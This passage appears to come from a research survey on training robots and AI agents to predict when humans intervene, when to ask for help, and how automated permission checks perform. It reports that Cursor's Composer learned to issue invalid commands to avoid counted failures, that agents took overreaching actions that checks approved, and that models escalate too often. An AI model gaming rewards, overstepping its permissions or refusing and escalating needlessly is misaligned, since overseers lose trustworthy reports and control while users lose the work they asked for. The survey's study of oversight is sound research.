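Q measures how good an action is. The first term is the value of what the person would do, the second is the average value of what they expect the robot to do, and c is the effort of taking over. Φ turns the result into a probability. A result of 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84% and −1 becomes 16%.

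Apart from Φ, this is almost the definition of the value of intervention, as the person judged it at the time. If the theory were true and people judged well, takeovers would show when human involvement helps.

However, the timing of takeovers cannot distinguish the robot's faults from the operator's nervousness. If the person's action is better than the robot's by 2 and c is 1, the probability of a takeover is 84%. It is also 84% if the difference is only 1 but the operator is nervous and has a c of 0. The researchers set c by hand for each task, so the model would probably count an unusually nervous operator's takeovers as evidence that the robot was acting badly.

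Q is also unknown, but people are assumed to choose each action with probability proportional to e^Q, so they choose better actions more often. Differences in Q then equal differences in the logarithms of those probabilities. Korkmaz and Bıyık can therefore train two networks, one to predict what the person would do and one to predict what the person expects the robot to do. Half of the training loss concerns whether the person took over, and half what they did next. The first network becomes the robot's new controller, and the second is discarded after training.

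On a real robot arm that had to push a block through a matching hole, the method reached 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each. In a separate study with 10 participants, the model predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network or always guessing that nobody would step in. The simulation results are weaker evidence for the theory because the simulated humans took over according to the same formula.

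The finished robot acts alone and does not ask for help. Korkmaz and Bıyık note that they assume people predict the robot accurately, and that their model considers only the current moment. The model therefore can't represent someone who waits to see whether the robot will recover.

### Robots that ask for help

In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot decides when to hand over control. It asks if either of two measures is too high:

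Novelty(s) > δ or Risk(s, a) > β

The researchers measure novelty by training several versions of the robot's controller on different samples of the data and checking how much their proposed actions differ. Risk is 1 minus the estimated chance of completing the task, with later success counting for less. The two measures catch different problems. For example, moving a fork towards someone's mouth may be familiar to a robot but still leave little room for error.

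The user sets how often the robot should ask for help, such as in 5% of steps, and the thresholds δ and β are then the levels that only 5% of past situations exceeded. The robot takes back control when its proposed action is close to what the human is doing and its estimated risk is low.

With this rule, robots completed every trial of a simulated task and a physical cable-routing task. Ten people also supervised three simulated robots while doing a concentration task. The robots performed 80% better than with the next best method, and the people performed 58% better. This is direct evidence that a robot can learn when to ask for help and that asking can improve performance.

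The rule assumes that a person can help wherever the robot is unsure or likely to fail, and it doesn't depend on a theory of why people step in. Like the risk-based monitors in the previous section, it therefore can't separate hopeless situations from ones a human could rescue. The budget also causes a problem as the robot improves, because even an excellent robot has a riskiest 5% of situations.

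Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, try to learn the human's own rule. Their method, AIM, trains a score that stands in for the person's decision to intervene. In situations the expert has handled, the expert's action gets a target of −1. The robot's action gets a target of +1 if it differs from the expert's by more than a set amount:

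loss = (score(s, a\_expert) + 1)² + f · (score(s, a\_robot) − 1)²

f is 1 if the two actions differ by more than that amount and 0 otherwise. A second loss spreads high scores back to earlier situations so that the robot can ask before it makes the mistake. As the robot comes to act like the expert, fewer of its actions get the target of +1 and it should ask less.

Cai and colleagues report that AIM improves on ThriftyDAgger by 40% in the amount of human takeover and in learning efficiency. In their driving test, both methods were allowed 2,000 steps of expert involvement. AIM succeeded 82% of the time and ThriftyDAgger 58%, a relative improvement of about 41%. The expert controlled 24% of the steps with AIM and 21% with ThriftyDAgger, so the gain in this test came from learning more from each step of help. In a grid world, AIM also reduced the amount of help, using 400 expert steps instead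 of 2,000 and succeeding 63% of the time instead of 42%.

The experts in AIM's tests were trained neural networks, not people, and in the opening phase they intervened whenever the robot's action differed enough from their own. AIM's assumption about when experts intervene was therefore true by construction. The tests show that a robot can learn such a rule and use it well, but they don't show whether people follow it.

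The methods differ in what they assume and in how far researchers have tested them with people:

| Source | When a human steps in, or should | What the tests measured | Real people in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | An action would be catastrophic | Blocking | Two of the authors |
| Spencer and colleagues | The robot is no longer good enough | Acting | An expert driver |
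| Liu and colleagues (Sirius) | The robot has just acted badly | Acting | One operator per task |
| Korkmaz and Bıyık | The human expects to do better, by more than the effort involved | Acting and predicting takeovers | 10 participants in the prediction study |
| Hoque and colleagues | The situation is new or risky | Acting and asking | 10 participants in the user study |
| Cai and colleagues | The robot's action differs from the expert's | Acting and asking | None |

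### What people do when they take over

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested some of these theories on real behaviour. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. The researchers separately trained a strong controller for each task and used it to estimate how good each situation and action was.

The quality of the robot's current action barely predicted when people took over. Recent progress was a better predictor, and people tended to step in after the robot had stalled or lost ground for a while. This counts against theories in which people react to a single bad action, including AIM's. But the paper describes participants as intervening when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers had told them to do this, the instructions would partly explain the result.

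Even the progress theory predicted takeovers poorly. It identified 61% of the moments when people intervened, but only 17.5% of its predictions were right. A theory based on the quality of the current action identified 45% of those moments, and 11% of its predictions were right. Random guessing scored about 8% on both measures.

People's corrections were also worse than most of the methods assume. The researchers estimated that after an average takeover action, the robot needed about three times as many steps to finish as it would have after the best available action. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal than when the person stepped in. The person's action was better than the robot's own in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

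Some of these corrections may have been better than they look, since the person might have been following a different plan, such as grasping an object from the other side. People also had to steer the arm with an unfamiliar kind of control, though all had some experience operating robots remotely. Still, humans clearly did not do better than the robot in every logged takeover.

Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat corrections as suggestions. Their method, Q-OIL, gives the robot a small bonus for actions taken during a takeover, which encourages it to try similar ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning would pass part of this bonus back to the moments before the takeover and so reward the mistakes that made the person step in. To prevent this, Q-OIL keeps two estimates of value and trains them towards different targets:

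- Task value: reward + γ · next task value
- Value with bonus: reward + bonus + γ · next task value

γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Both estimates look ahead using the task value, which never includes the bonus, so the bonus stays with the takeover itself. A two-armed robot trained this way put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in half of its attempts, while a robot trained with the best alternative never did. This too is a result about acting, since the human still decided when to take over.

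The study also shows that simulated humans can distort comparisons between methods. Four people supervised robots that were learning by six methods, and the researchers ranked the methods by final success. Simulated humans who intervened when progress stalled produced the same ranking, but those who reacted to the quality of the current action produced a different one, which favoured HG-DAgger. AIM's advantage over the other methods might therefore change with real supervisors.

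### Late, nervous and inattentive supervisors

A supervisor who takes over just before a car hits a tree shows how to avoid the tree, but not how to stay on the road. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) measured the effect of late takeovers on a simulated humanoid robot. With the same amount of expert data, HG-DAgger earned a reward of 4,165 with prompt takeovers and 3,343 with late ones.

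They also had people supervise simulated cars. On a crowded highway, a version of expert intervention learning crashed or left the road in every test and travelled 130 units on average. HG-DAgger, which doesn't learn from the periods when the supervisor doesn't intervene, travelled 510 units and failed in 85% of tests. Zhu and colleagues explain that the supervisors reacted late, so bad driving before they intervened counted as approved. At a roundabout and an intersection, however, expert intervention learning failed slightly less often than HG-DAgger.

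Their remedy is to have supervisors rate how late each takeover was, from 1 (after a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent a crash). The method then compares stretches of driving. If a relaxed supervisor stepped in during one stretch, and an equally or more attentive supervisor did not step in during another, the driving in the first was probably worse. From many such comparisons, the method learns to score how bad each action is. On the highway, cars trained this way travelled 928 units and failed in 34% of tests. When the researchers replaced the supervisors' ratings with rough guesses about the delay, the failure rate rose to 58%.

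Supervisors can also intervene too early. Spencer and colleagues varied how readily a simulated expert stepped in, and found that stepping in too early slowed learning because the robot rarely got far enough to make informative mistakes. The robot learned almost nothing from an expert who hardly ever intervened. In another test, an expert who judged similar-looking situations differently limited performance, and more data did not remove the limit.

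The hardest case is a supervisor who isn't watching. Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands even when prompted to decide, and a robot's supervisor may get no prompt. If the supervisor misses a mistake, Expert intervention learning would treat it as good enough, Sirius would imitate it as normal robot behaviour, and MILE would take it as evidence that the person expected the robot to do well. HG-DAgger would learn neither to repeat the mistake nor to avoid it.

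Zhu and colleagues partly avoid this problem because their method gives little weight to silence from an inattentive supervisor. They also let the cars drive with nobody watching and labelled every run that ended in a crash or off the road as a level 4 failure. Without these runs, the failure rate on the highway was 50% instead of 34%. The simulator could supply the labels because it registers every crash, but a robot that packs the wrong part triggers no such signal.

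## Language models trained to predict human intervention

When a web agent orders the wrong brand of toothpaste, often the only sign of the mistake is that the user stops the agent and takes over. Guo and colleagues trained language models on records of such interventions, and their experiment is the most direct test so far of what a language model learns from them.

### The CowCorpus experiment

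The dataset, called CowCorpus, comes from 20 people who each completed ten assigned tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and ten of their own choice. The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, highlighted each action on the page before taking it. The user could let it go ahead, pause it or take over. In total, the agent took 2,748 steps and the users took 1,476.

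Participants gave three main reasons for stepping in. Sometimes the agent had made an error or was repeating itself. Sometimes the user had left a preference out of the instructions and noticed only when the agent acted against it. And sometimes the agent couldn't handle part of a website, such as a drop-down menu or a captcha.

A model could learn some of these reasons from the log, such as a captcha, which is visible in the screenshot. Other reasons aren't in the log. For example, some people took over early because the agent had already failed at the same task. They could try each task up to three times but submitted only one attempt, so the data don't include the earlier failure.

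Guo and colleagues fine-tuned two open-weight models, Gemma 27B and the smaller LLaVA 8B, on 1,247 steps. They tested them on another 251 steps, of which 37 were interventions, and used three measures:

- Step accuracy is the share of steps at which the model correctly predicted whether the user would step in.
- F1 combines recall, the share of interventions the model predicted, with precision, the share of its alarms that were right. It equals 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).
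- The timing score rewards an alarm at exactly the right step and penalises earlier false alarms, more heavily the earlier they come.

For each intervention, the published formula for the timing score is

σ(h − 0.2 · Σd²) / σ(1)

where h is 1 if the model raised an alarm at the right step and 0 if not, d is the number of steps between an earlier false alarm and the intervention, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The formula can't be quite what the researchers computed, because it would give a model that never asks a score of 0.68, and they report 0.

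The table compares the trained models with three commercial models that received instructions but no training. The alarm counts follow from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Interventions caught (of 37) | False alarms | Step accuracy | F1 | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 85.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Always ask | 37 | 214 | 14.7% | 0.26 | 0.151 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 36 | 74.1% | 0.20 | 0.147 |
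| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12 | 55 | 68.1% | 0.23 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 59 | 68.1% | 0.29 | 0.262 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two examples and reasoning | 21 | 74 | 64.1% | 0.32 | 0.243 |
| LLaVA 8B, fine-tuned | 8 | 9 | 81.7% | 0.30 | 0.201 |
| Gemma 27B, fine-tuned | 8 | 8 | 85.3% | 0.30 | 0.303 |

The fine-tuned Gemma was exactly as accurate as a model that never asks, because it asked correctly eight times and incorrectly eight times. Its timing score is 0.01 higher than Claude 4 Sonnet's, but with 37 interventions, asking at the right time once more can raise the average by almost 0.03. The paper's headline improvement of 61.4–63.4% is the percentage-point gain in step accuracy over the same two models before training. Before training, Gemma asked at nearly nine steps in ten, so most of its gain came from learning to ask less often.

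Training taught the model something about when people intervene. When it predicted an intervention, it was right half the time, compared with about 15% for random predictions and 18–22% for the commercial models in the table. Gemini, with examples and reasoning, caught 13 more interventions but raised 66 more false alarms, so it is more useful if catching one intervention matters more than avoiding about five needless questions. The commercial models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may predict better.

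### What the models had to predict

All these tests measured how well models predicted what the user did, so correctly predicting a pointless takeover counted as much as correctly predicting a useful one.

The timing score can penalize good judgment. Suppose a user asks for toothpaste without naming a brand, then intervenes at the sixth step when the agent picks the wrong one. The best time to ask about the brand was at the first step, but a model that asked then would score only about 0.02 out of 1 under the published formula, even if it also flagged the sixth step.

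The researchers also left out the group they call hands-off, because its data contained no interventions to predict. These users did the same ten set tasks as everyone else, so their sessions show how the agent performed without intervention. Comparing their results with other users' would have given only a rough idea of the value of intervention, because people chose their own style and the hands-off users may have differed in other ways.

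A side experiment in the paper fits the view that the models were predicting habit. When the researchers had the models reason before answering, timing scores fell from 0.293 to 0.164 for Claude 4 Sonnet and from 0.262 to 0.237 for Gemini. Guo and colleagues suggest that people often step in intuitively, so a model that looks for a logical justification predicts the intervention too late. With so few interventions, part of the drop could be due to chance.

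### Models for each style of user

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA separately on data from each of the other three groups, producing three specialised models. They call these groups "takeover" (late interventions, after which the user keeps control), "hands-on" (frequent interventions) and "collaborative" (brief corrections).

The hands-on and collaborative models each did best on their own group, but on the takeover group, the hands-on model did better than the takeover model. The researchers blame this on a lack of data, since the takeover group had only 11 interventions in 131 steps, while the hands-on group had 37 in 296.

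If the models had learned only when an agent needs help, training on a particular group should have made little difference, at least on the set tasks. The improvement suggests the models learned how each group behaves. This can still be useful, because people differ in what they want from an agent and in how well they can correct it. But some hands-on users may intervene out of nervousness, and a model fitted to them would learn to predict those interventions too.

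### The user study

Guo and colleagues then built the specialised models into a browser agent that asked for help only when it predicted an intervention. Sixteen people used it and answered six questions about effort, control, speed and similar matters on a seven-point scale. Their ratings averaged 36.8% higher than those the original participants gave the earlier agent. The rating for saving time, for example, rose from 4.05 to 5.25.

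The agent that carried out the tasks was the same as before, and the researchers attribute the whole gain to predicting interventions, but their comparison can't establish that. Only four of the 16 users had used the earlier agent, and those four may have been the ones who liked it most. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the old or new version. They also had no group using an agent that asked equally often but at arbitrary moments, so people may simply have liked being interrupted less. If the specialised models caught no more interventions than the LLaVA model they came from, the agent didn't ask at about four in five of the moments when users would have stepped in.

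The study is reasonable evidence that people prefer this agent to one they have to watch all the time. It has no data on whether the agent completed more tasks or made fewer serious mistakes.

### Labels assigned in hindsight

In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of label to train HiSentinel, a small model that checks each action a coding agent proposes before the action runs. HiSentinel can allow the action, send the agent back with advice, or pause and ask a human a question. Only the pause counts as deference in the sense used here.

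The training data consist of 6,923 decision points from recorded coding sessions, about a third of them from the sessions with real developers that Baumann and colleagues collected. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 labelled each point after seeing how the session went on. It followed written criteria, which came down to three questions:

1. Does the problem seriously threaten the task, or is the action merely untidy?
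2. Has the agent already noticed the problem and begun to fix it?
3. What loss would an intervention prevent, or what obstacle would it remove?

People then reviewed the 2,252 points at which GPT-5.5 had favoured an intervention and rejected 570 (25.3%). Most of the rejected labels concerned mistakes the agent could recover from or was already correcting, or pauses that came too early. The review concentrated on proposed interventions, so it could remove needless ones but was less likely to find points where GPT-5.5 should have favoured one but didn't.

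Real pauses are rare in coding logs, so the researchers created more examples from places where an agent had asked a developer a question. They removed the question and the answer, then trained the model to recognise that a question was needed there. They kept only questions whose answers the agent needed to continue. This selection brings the training target closer to the cases where asking helps, whereas training on every question would have taught the model to predict when agents ask.

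Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that each recorded session has only one continuation, so nobody observed what would have happened under the other choice. Their labels are therefore informed judgments, not measured differences between outcomes. Zhang and colleagues measured these differences by replaying household tasks, but replaying recorded work by real developers is much harder.

HiSentinel has to decide before the action runs, when the outcome is unknown. The researchers therefore used two models in training. A large "teacher" saw the recorded outcome, while the small "student" saw only what had happened up to that point. The student minimised

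label loss + λ · m · (gap between the teacher's and the student's probabilities)

The first term trains the student to reproduce the labels. The second pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, with a strength set by λ, which is at most 0.25. The switch m is 1 only if the teacher's prediction was correct and the outcome had raised its probability for the correct answer. For example, if the teacher gives a needed intervention a probability of 0.6 without the outcome and 0.9 with it, the second term pulls the student towards 0.9. If the outcome lowers the probability to 0.5, m is 0 and the student learns only from the label.

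### Whether HiSentinel's interventions helped

On held-out decision points, the larger version of HiSentinel reached an F1 of 0.79 for interventions. This score cannot be compared with the 0.30 on CowCorpus, because Zhao and colleagues selected critical moments, while CowCorpus included every step. The model was much better at recognising pauses (0.93) than when to redirect the agent (0.66). Pauses may have been easier because many pause examples came from moments when an agent had already decided to ask.

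The more informative test was whether agents completed more tasks. Unlike the tests on CowCorpus, it didn't depend on agreement with anyone's past behaviour:

| Coding agent | Software problems solved (50 tasks) | Tasks with missing details solved (100 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 30% → 44% | 23% → 33% |
| Devstral | 20% → 30% | 19% → 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% → 66% | 58% → 61% |

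In one case, an agent had to stop a program from showing certain needless warnings. It proposed adding a condition that did nothing, and HiSentinel blocked the edit. The agent then looked at the code again and moved the check to a place where it worked. Without the intervention, the agent failed the task.

With Qwen3-Coder, HiSentinel intervened 242 times on the 50 software problems. The researchers rated 109 of these interventions beneficial, 106 neutral and 27 harmful, judging each by what was known at the time. The interventions raised the number of problems solved from 15 to 22, with eight newly solved and one newly failed.

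These numbers are small, and other changes can affect them. When Zhao and colleagues tried to save computation by storing intermediate results, only 13 of 896 matched decisions changed, but the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 18. This matters for their claim about hindsight, because the agent also solved 18 tasks with a teacher that couldn't see outcomes, and 17 with no teacher. The full method's advantage over the teacher without hindsight is no larger than the effect of a technical change. The gain over having no HiSentinel is better supported, since it appeared with all three agents and in both sets of tasks.

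The tests also used a language model in place of a real user. It had the complete task description and, when HiSentinel paused, gave only the information requested. A real developer may not know the answer, or may answer without reading the question. The results therefore show that a small model can learn to tell when an agent lacks necessary information, but they don't show whether it can learn to tell when a particular person could supply it.

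### Checks that follow written rules

A developer can also leave intervention records out of training and use them only for testing. For example, Anthropic used employees' refusals only as a source of test cases for the automated check it described in March 2026. The check follows written criteria, including more than twenty rules about what to block.

The check works in two stages. A quick filter, told to block when in doubt, missed 6.6% of the 52 real overreaching actions and stopped 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower stage then reasons about whatever the filter stopped. It cut false alarms to 0.4%, but it also released some overreaching actions that the filter had correctly stopped, which raised the share that got through to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true final miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

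Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were errors about consent, such as counting an earlier approval as permission for a new action. The check could also take the request "Clean up the PR" (a PR is a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried to correct these errors by rewording the instructions, but every fix it found made the check worse overall.

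The check's errors also depended on what information it was given. Anthropic hides the agent's own explanations from it so that they can't persuade it to allow a bad action. A version given only the agent's commands, without the user's messages, missed the fewest overreaching actions but blocked things the user had clearly requested. The check therefore needs the user's words to judge permission, though they are also the main source of its mistakes about permission.

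Other companies' checks have the same weakness. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the automated checks in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code, and found that they wrongly approved 54–93% of actions that went beyond the user's request. In one example, an agent proposed deleting another user's files and the check approved it. The tasks were specially designed, so the rates don't carry over to everyday use. But the results suggest that mistakes about consent are common even when a check has not learned from approval records.

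Training on approvals would probably make this worse. In an approval log, a user who accepted the last action is more likely to accept the next, so a good predictor should give earlier approvals a lot of weight. An early filter in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, seems to have worked this way. Jackson and colleagues report that it hid suggestions that scored below 15%, and that one of its 11 inputs was whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Relying on earlier approvals is sensible for suggested code, which the user can ignore, but for deletions it is the error that Anthropic's engineers were trying to remove.

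Testing a reviewer on actions that users approved can cause a similar problem. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the reviewer that OpenAI built for Codex, which also applies a written policy. The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that users had approved, which OpenAI treats as a measure of usability. A reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. OpenAI therefore ran separate safety tests with invented cases, in which the reviewer blocked 90.3% of overreaching actions.

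### Predicting permissions and edits

Several other models do learn from users' decisions. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang et al., 2025) asked 205 people which personal data an AI assistant should be allowed to share in various imagined situations. Its model predicts a person's answers from their earlier decisions and those of people with similar preferences. The predictions were 85.1% accurate overall and 94.4% accurate when the model's confidence was high.

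Accuracy was only 66.9% without any history of the person's decisions, and adding decisions from one to four earlier requests raised it by 10.8%. The model evidently learned something about individuals. This is partly desirable for privacy, where there may be no correct answer beyond the person's own preference. But Wu and colleagues also found that participants often granted too much access or too little, and a model that predicted their decisions perfectly would repeat those mistakes.

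In *Edit Recommendation*, Kikuta (2026) used real chat logs to predict what changes users would request after a language model had written something for them. Some requests were inherently hard to predict, so Kikuta trained a second model to withhold suggestions that were unlikely to be correct. When suggestions were shown, the share of cases with a correct one among five attempts rose by 12–25 percentage points. The second model learned when a user's next request is predictable, which is useful for saving effort, but a predictable request can still make the text worse.

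Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learns from users' reactions while in use. Jackson and colleagues compared versions of it and found that after this training, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. An edit staying in the code is better evidence of quality than a click on "accept", though users may keep bad code without noticing.

Composer also learned to issue invalid commands deliberately on tasks it would probably fail. Its developers had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so those attempts never counted against it. The developers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

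### Imitating corrections that are always right

All of these results mix two problems. People's decisions may be poor, and a model may learn the wrong lesson from good ones. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, separated the two problems by replacing the human supervisor with a rule that always gave the right answer. Human annotators who checked the rule's decisions agreed with nearly all of them.

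The agents received short requests such as "Ship the Sam draft now". Each request was tested in two situations with the same wording, and the agent should have acted when only one item matched and asked when more than one did. When an agent asked needlessly, a rule supplied the correct action. The researchers then trained five small language models to imitate these corrections, and compared the results with those of a narrower edit to the layers where each model's decision to ask formed.

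Imitation worked better than the narrow edit on three of the models, and on a fourth the results varied from run to run. After imitation training, the fifth model, Qwen2.5-3B, failed the test of whether it still asked for clarification when a request was ambiguous. It also started repeating questions that the user had already answered. The narrow edit avoided both problems. The researchers twice proposed a rule for predicting which method would suit a new model, and both rules failed.

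In four of the five models, the internal activity contained a correct signal that the request was clear, even when the model went on to ask. Changing that signal had no effect on the decision. A model can therefore contain the information that appropriate deference requires without using it to decide, and training on corrections doesn't always teach the model to use it. These were small models in an artificial setting, so larger ones may behave differently.

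### Learned judgment and learned habit

The CowCorpus results show that the models learned users' habits of intervening. The models may also have learned some judgment, since people often have good reasons to step in, but the tests measured agreement with users whether or not the users were right. The same is true of the models that predict permissions and edit requests, although when the only standard is what a person wants, predicting that person well is most of the task.

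HiSentinel is the best evidence here of learned judgment, because agents finished more tasks with it than without it. But that judgment came largely from written criteria, GPT-5.5 and a human audit rather than from the interventions in the logs. The checks at Anthropic and OpenAI also apply criteria people wrote, and they did not learn from approvals. None of these experiments has shown that a language model can learn which interventions helped from the interventions alone.

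A randomised experiment with Guo and colleagues' agent could test this directly. If asking when the agent predicts an intervention improved the results more than asking at random moments, the model would have learned something about the value of intervention.

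## Whether learned deference becomes timidity

A model that learns its reviewers' habits may ask too often or too rarely, depending on those habits. A timid model asks more often than the value of intervention justifies. Timidity is easy to mistake for safety, because a model that asks a lot makes few mistakes on its own. Whether it asks too often depends on how much worse a mistake is than a question.

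### The threshold for asking

Suppose that asking a human always prevents the error. The agent should then ask when

p · E > A

where p is the probability that its action is wrong, E is the cost of an error and A is the cost of a question. Dividing by E gives a threshold: the agent should ask when p is above A / E.

Suppose an organisation considers an error five times as bad as a question. Its agent should ask when the risk of error is above 1/5, or 20%. But the organisation blames its reviewers for errors they miss and never for needless interruptions, so they act as if an error were 20 times as bad as a question. They step in whenever the risk is above 1/20, or 5%, and a model that imitates them perfectly learns that threshold.

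Now suppose the agent proposes 1,000 actions. The risk of error is 2% for 600 of them, 10% for 300 and 40% for 100. The costs below are in units of one question:

| Rule | Questions | Expected errors | Cost if an error costs 5 | Cost if an error costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask above 20% | 100 | 42 | 310 | 940 |
| Ask above 5% (the imitator) | 400 | 12 | 460 | 640 |
| Never ask | 0 | 82 | 410 | 1,640 |

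The imitator asks 300 more questions than the 20% rule and prevents 30 more errors. That is ten extra questions for each additional error prevented, twice as many as the organisation thinks preventing an error is worth. By the organisation's measure, copying the reviewers is worse than never asking.

The reviewers could still be right, since an organisation can underestimate how much its errors harm other people. The log doesn't show whether they are, because someone who steps in at a 5% risk may consider errors very harmful, or may agree with the organisation about the harm but mistake a 5% risk for a 20% one.

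As in the branch example, asking is less useful if reviewers miss errors. If they catch only half of the errors they are asked about, the organisation's threshold for asking rises from 20% to 40%.

### How a model learns to ask too much

One-sided blame distorts the reviewers' decisions before training begins. The way developers prepare the data and set rewards can add to the distortion.

Because interventions are rare, a developer may give them extra weight in training, as the robot system Sirius does with takeovers. Suppose reviewers intervene at 5% of steps, and the developer rebalances the data so that interventions make up half of it. This multiplies the odds of an intervention by 19, so the agent predicts a 50% chance of intervention at a step where the true chance is 5%. If the agent asks whenever the predicted chance is above 20%, it will ask whenever the true chance is above 1.3%.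 The developer can correct this by dividing the predicted odds by 19, or by choosing the threshold on data with the natural mix.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju proved that when an agent misjudges its own accuracy by a fixed amount, its expected cost rises with the size of the error. For example, an agent that should escalate when its accuracy is below 80%, but underestimates its accuracy by 10 percentage points, will escalate whenever its actual accuracy is below 90%.

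Labels can also reflect whichever reviewer is most cautious about each action. Suppose five people review every action, and the developer marks an action as needing a human if any of them objects. If each person independently objects to 10% of harmless actions, 41% of harmless actions will be marked. Records from ordinary use can also be biased toward caution, because people who frequently intervene supply most of the examples. Guo and colleagues' training data, for instance, left out the hands-off users.

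Rewards are another cause of timidity. If a model loses points for a bad action but not for a needless question, asking is always safer, as Cursor's Composer agent learned. The training method in *When and What to Ask* (2026) deliberately penalises premature answers, but it also rewards well-aimed questions, which encourages the model to be selective.

Even a simple reward for stopping implies a judgment about how bad a wrong answer is compared with an unnecessary stop. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a model can stop partway through a problem and collect a fixed reward, r. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the model maximises its expected reward by stopping whenever its chance of being wrong is above 1 − r. An r of 0.8 gives the organisation's 20% threshold, and an r of 0.95 gives the reviewers' 5%.

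*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adds a safeguard against excessive refusals. The researchers estimate how likely the model is to answer each question correctly. If those estimates imply that the model should refuse 30% of a batch but it refuses 45%, they cut the reward for refusing. This keeps the model from refusing everything, but a limit on the average rate doesn't ensure that it refuses the right questions.

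### How a model learns not to ask

Habitual approval instead teaches a model to ask too rarely. Users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts, and on Guo and colleagues' web data, a policy of never asking was as accurate as the best trained model. A model that always goes with the user's more likely response asks only when the chance of intervention is above 50%. Even if users intervened exactly when the model was wrong, that threshold would be right only if an error were just twice as bad as a question.

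Lowering the threshold for asking may not be enough if reviewers miss most dangers. Anthropic's testers refused only about 14% of dangerous commands, so a model that predicted their refusals perfectly, and asked only when the chance of refusal was at least 20%, would run a command without asking even if it could tell the command was dangerous.

The little direct evidence from models trained on interventions is mixed. Guo and colleagues' larger model asked far too often before training, but afterward it asked less than half as often as users stepped in. In Prakash and colleagues' grid world, by contrast, a blocker trained on little data stopped too many harmless actions.

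Most other experiments on asking don't use intervention records. They test models after prompting or other kinds of training, so they can't show which of these effects is stronger when a model learns from real reviewers.

### Escalation thresholds in eight models

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how readily eight language models escalate. The models predicted people's decisions in five areas: hotel cancellations, loan approvals, judgments of toxic comments, film preferences and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each prompt included a hint about how accurate the prediction was likely to be, for example, that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The model made its prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The basic prompt didn't mention costs.

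The researchers then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. The last column of the table converts this into the cost ratio that would justify it, using the threshold rule above:

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Implied cost of an error, in questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
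| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | no finite cost |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | no finite cost |

A value over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were always right, which no cost ratio could justify. Whether the other thresholds are right depends on the costs. For the organisation in the example, Qwen3.5-397B would be about right, GPT-5-mini would act too readily, and the last four models would be clearly timid.

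Model size, model family and confidence did not predict the threshold. Without a hint, Mixtral 8x7B behaved as if it were right 97% of the time, far above its real accuracy, yet it was among the models most inclined to escalate. So developers can't assume that an overconfident model will be less inclined to escalate.

The researchers next told two of the models that acting on a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which makes 75% accuracy the right threshold. They measured how often each model made the right choice between acting and escalating:

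| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs hardly helped Qwen3.5-9B unless it also reasoned before deciding. GPT-5-mini improved when given only the costs, perhaps because its lowest reasoning setting still allows some reasoning. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250, so their results are less precise.

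Fine-tuning worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked calculations that took the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with the cost of escalating. The model then made the right choice in at least 98% of cases in every test, including on film preferences, which were not in its training data. Because the targets were calculated rather than taken from reviewers' decisions, the model could not learn excess caution from reviewers.

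However, this method needs a good estimate of accuracy. Without the hint, the trained model could use a threshold correctly but had not learned to judge its own chance of error, so it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. Its share of right choices fell to about 84% overall, and to between 48% and 68% when an error was penalized four times as heavily as escalating.

### Questions and interruptions in Claude Code

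Anthropic found that Claude Code asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that the gap between its questions and users' interruptions grew as tasks got harder. On the most complex tasks, it asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a software vendor's summary of the study. In Baumann and colleagues' open-source sessions, by contrast, users interrupted more often than the agent asked.

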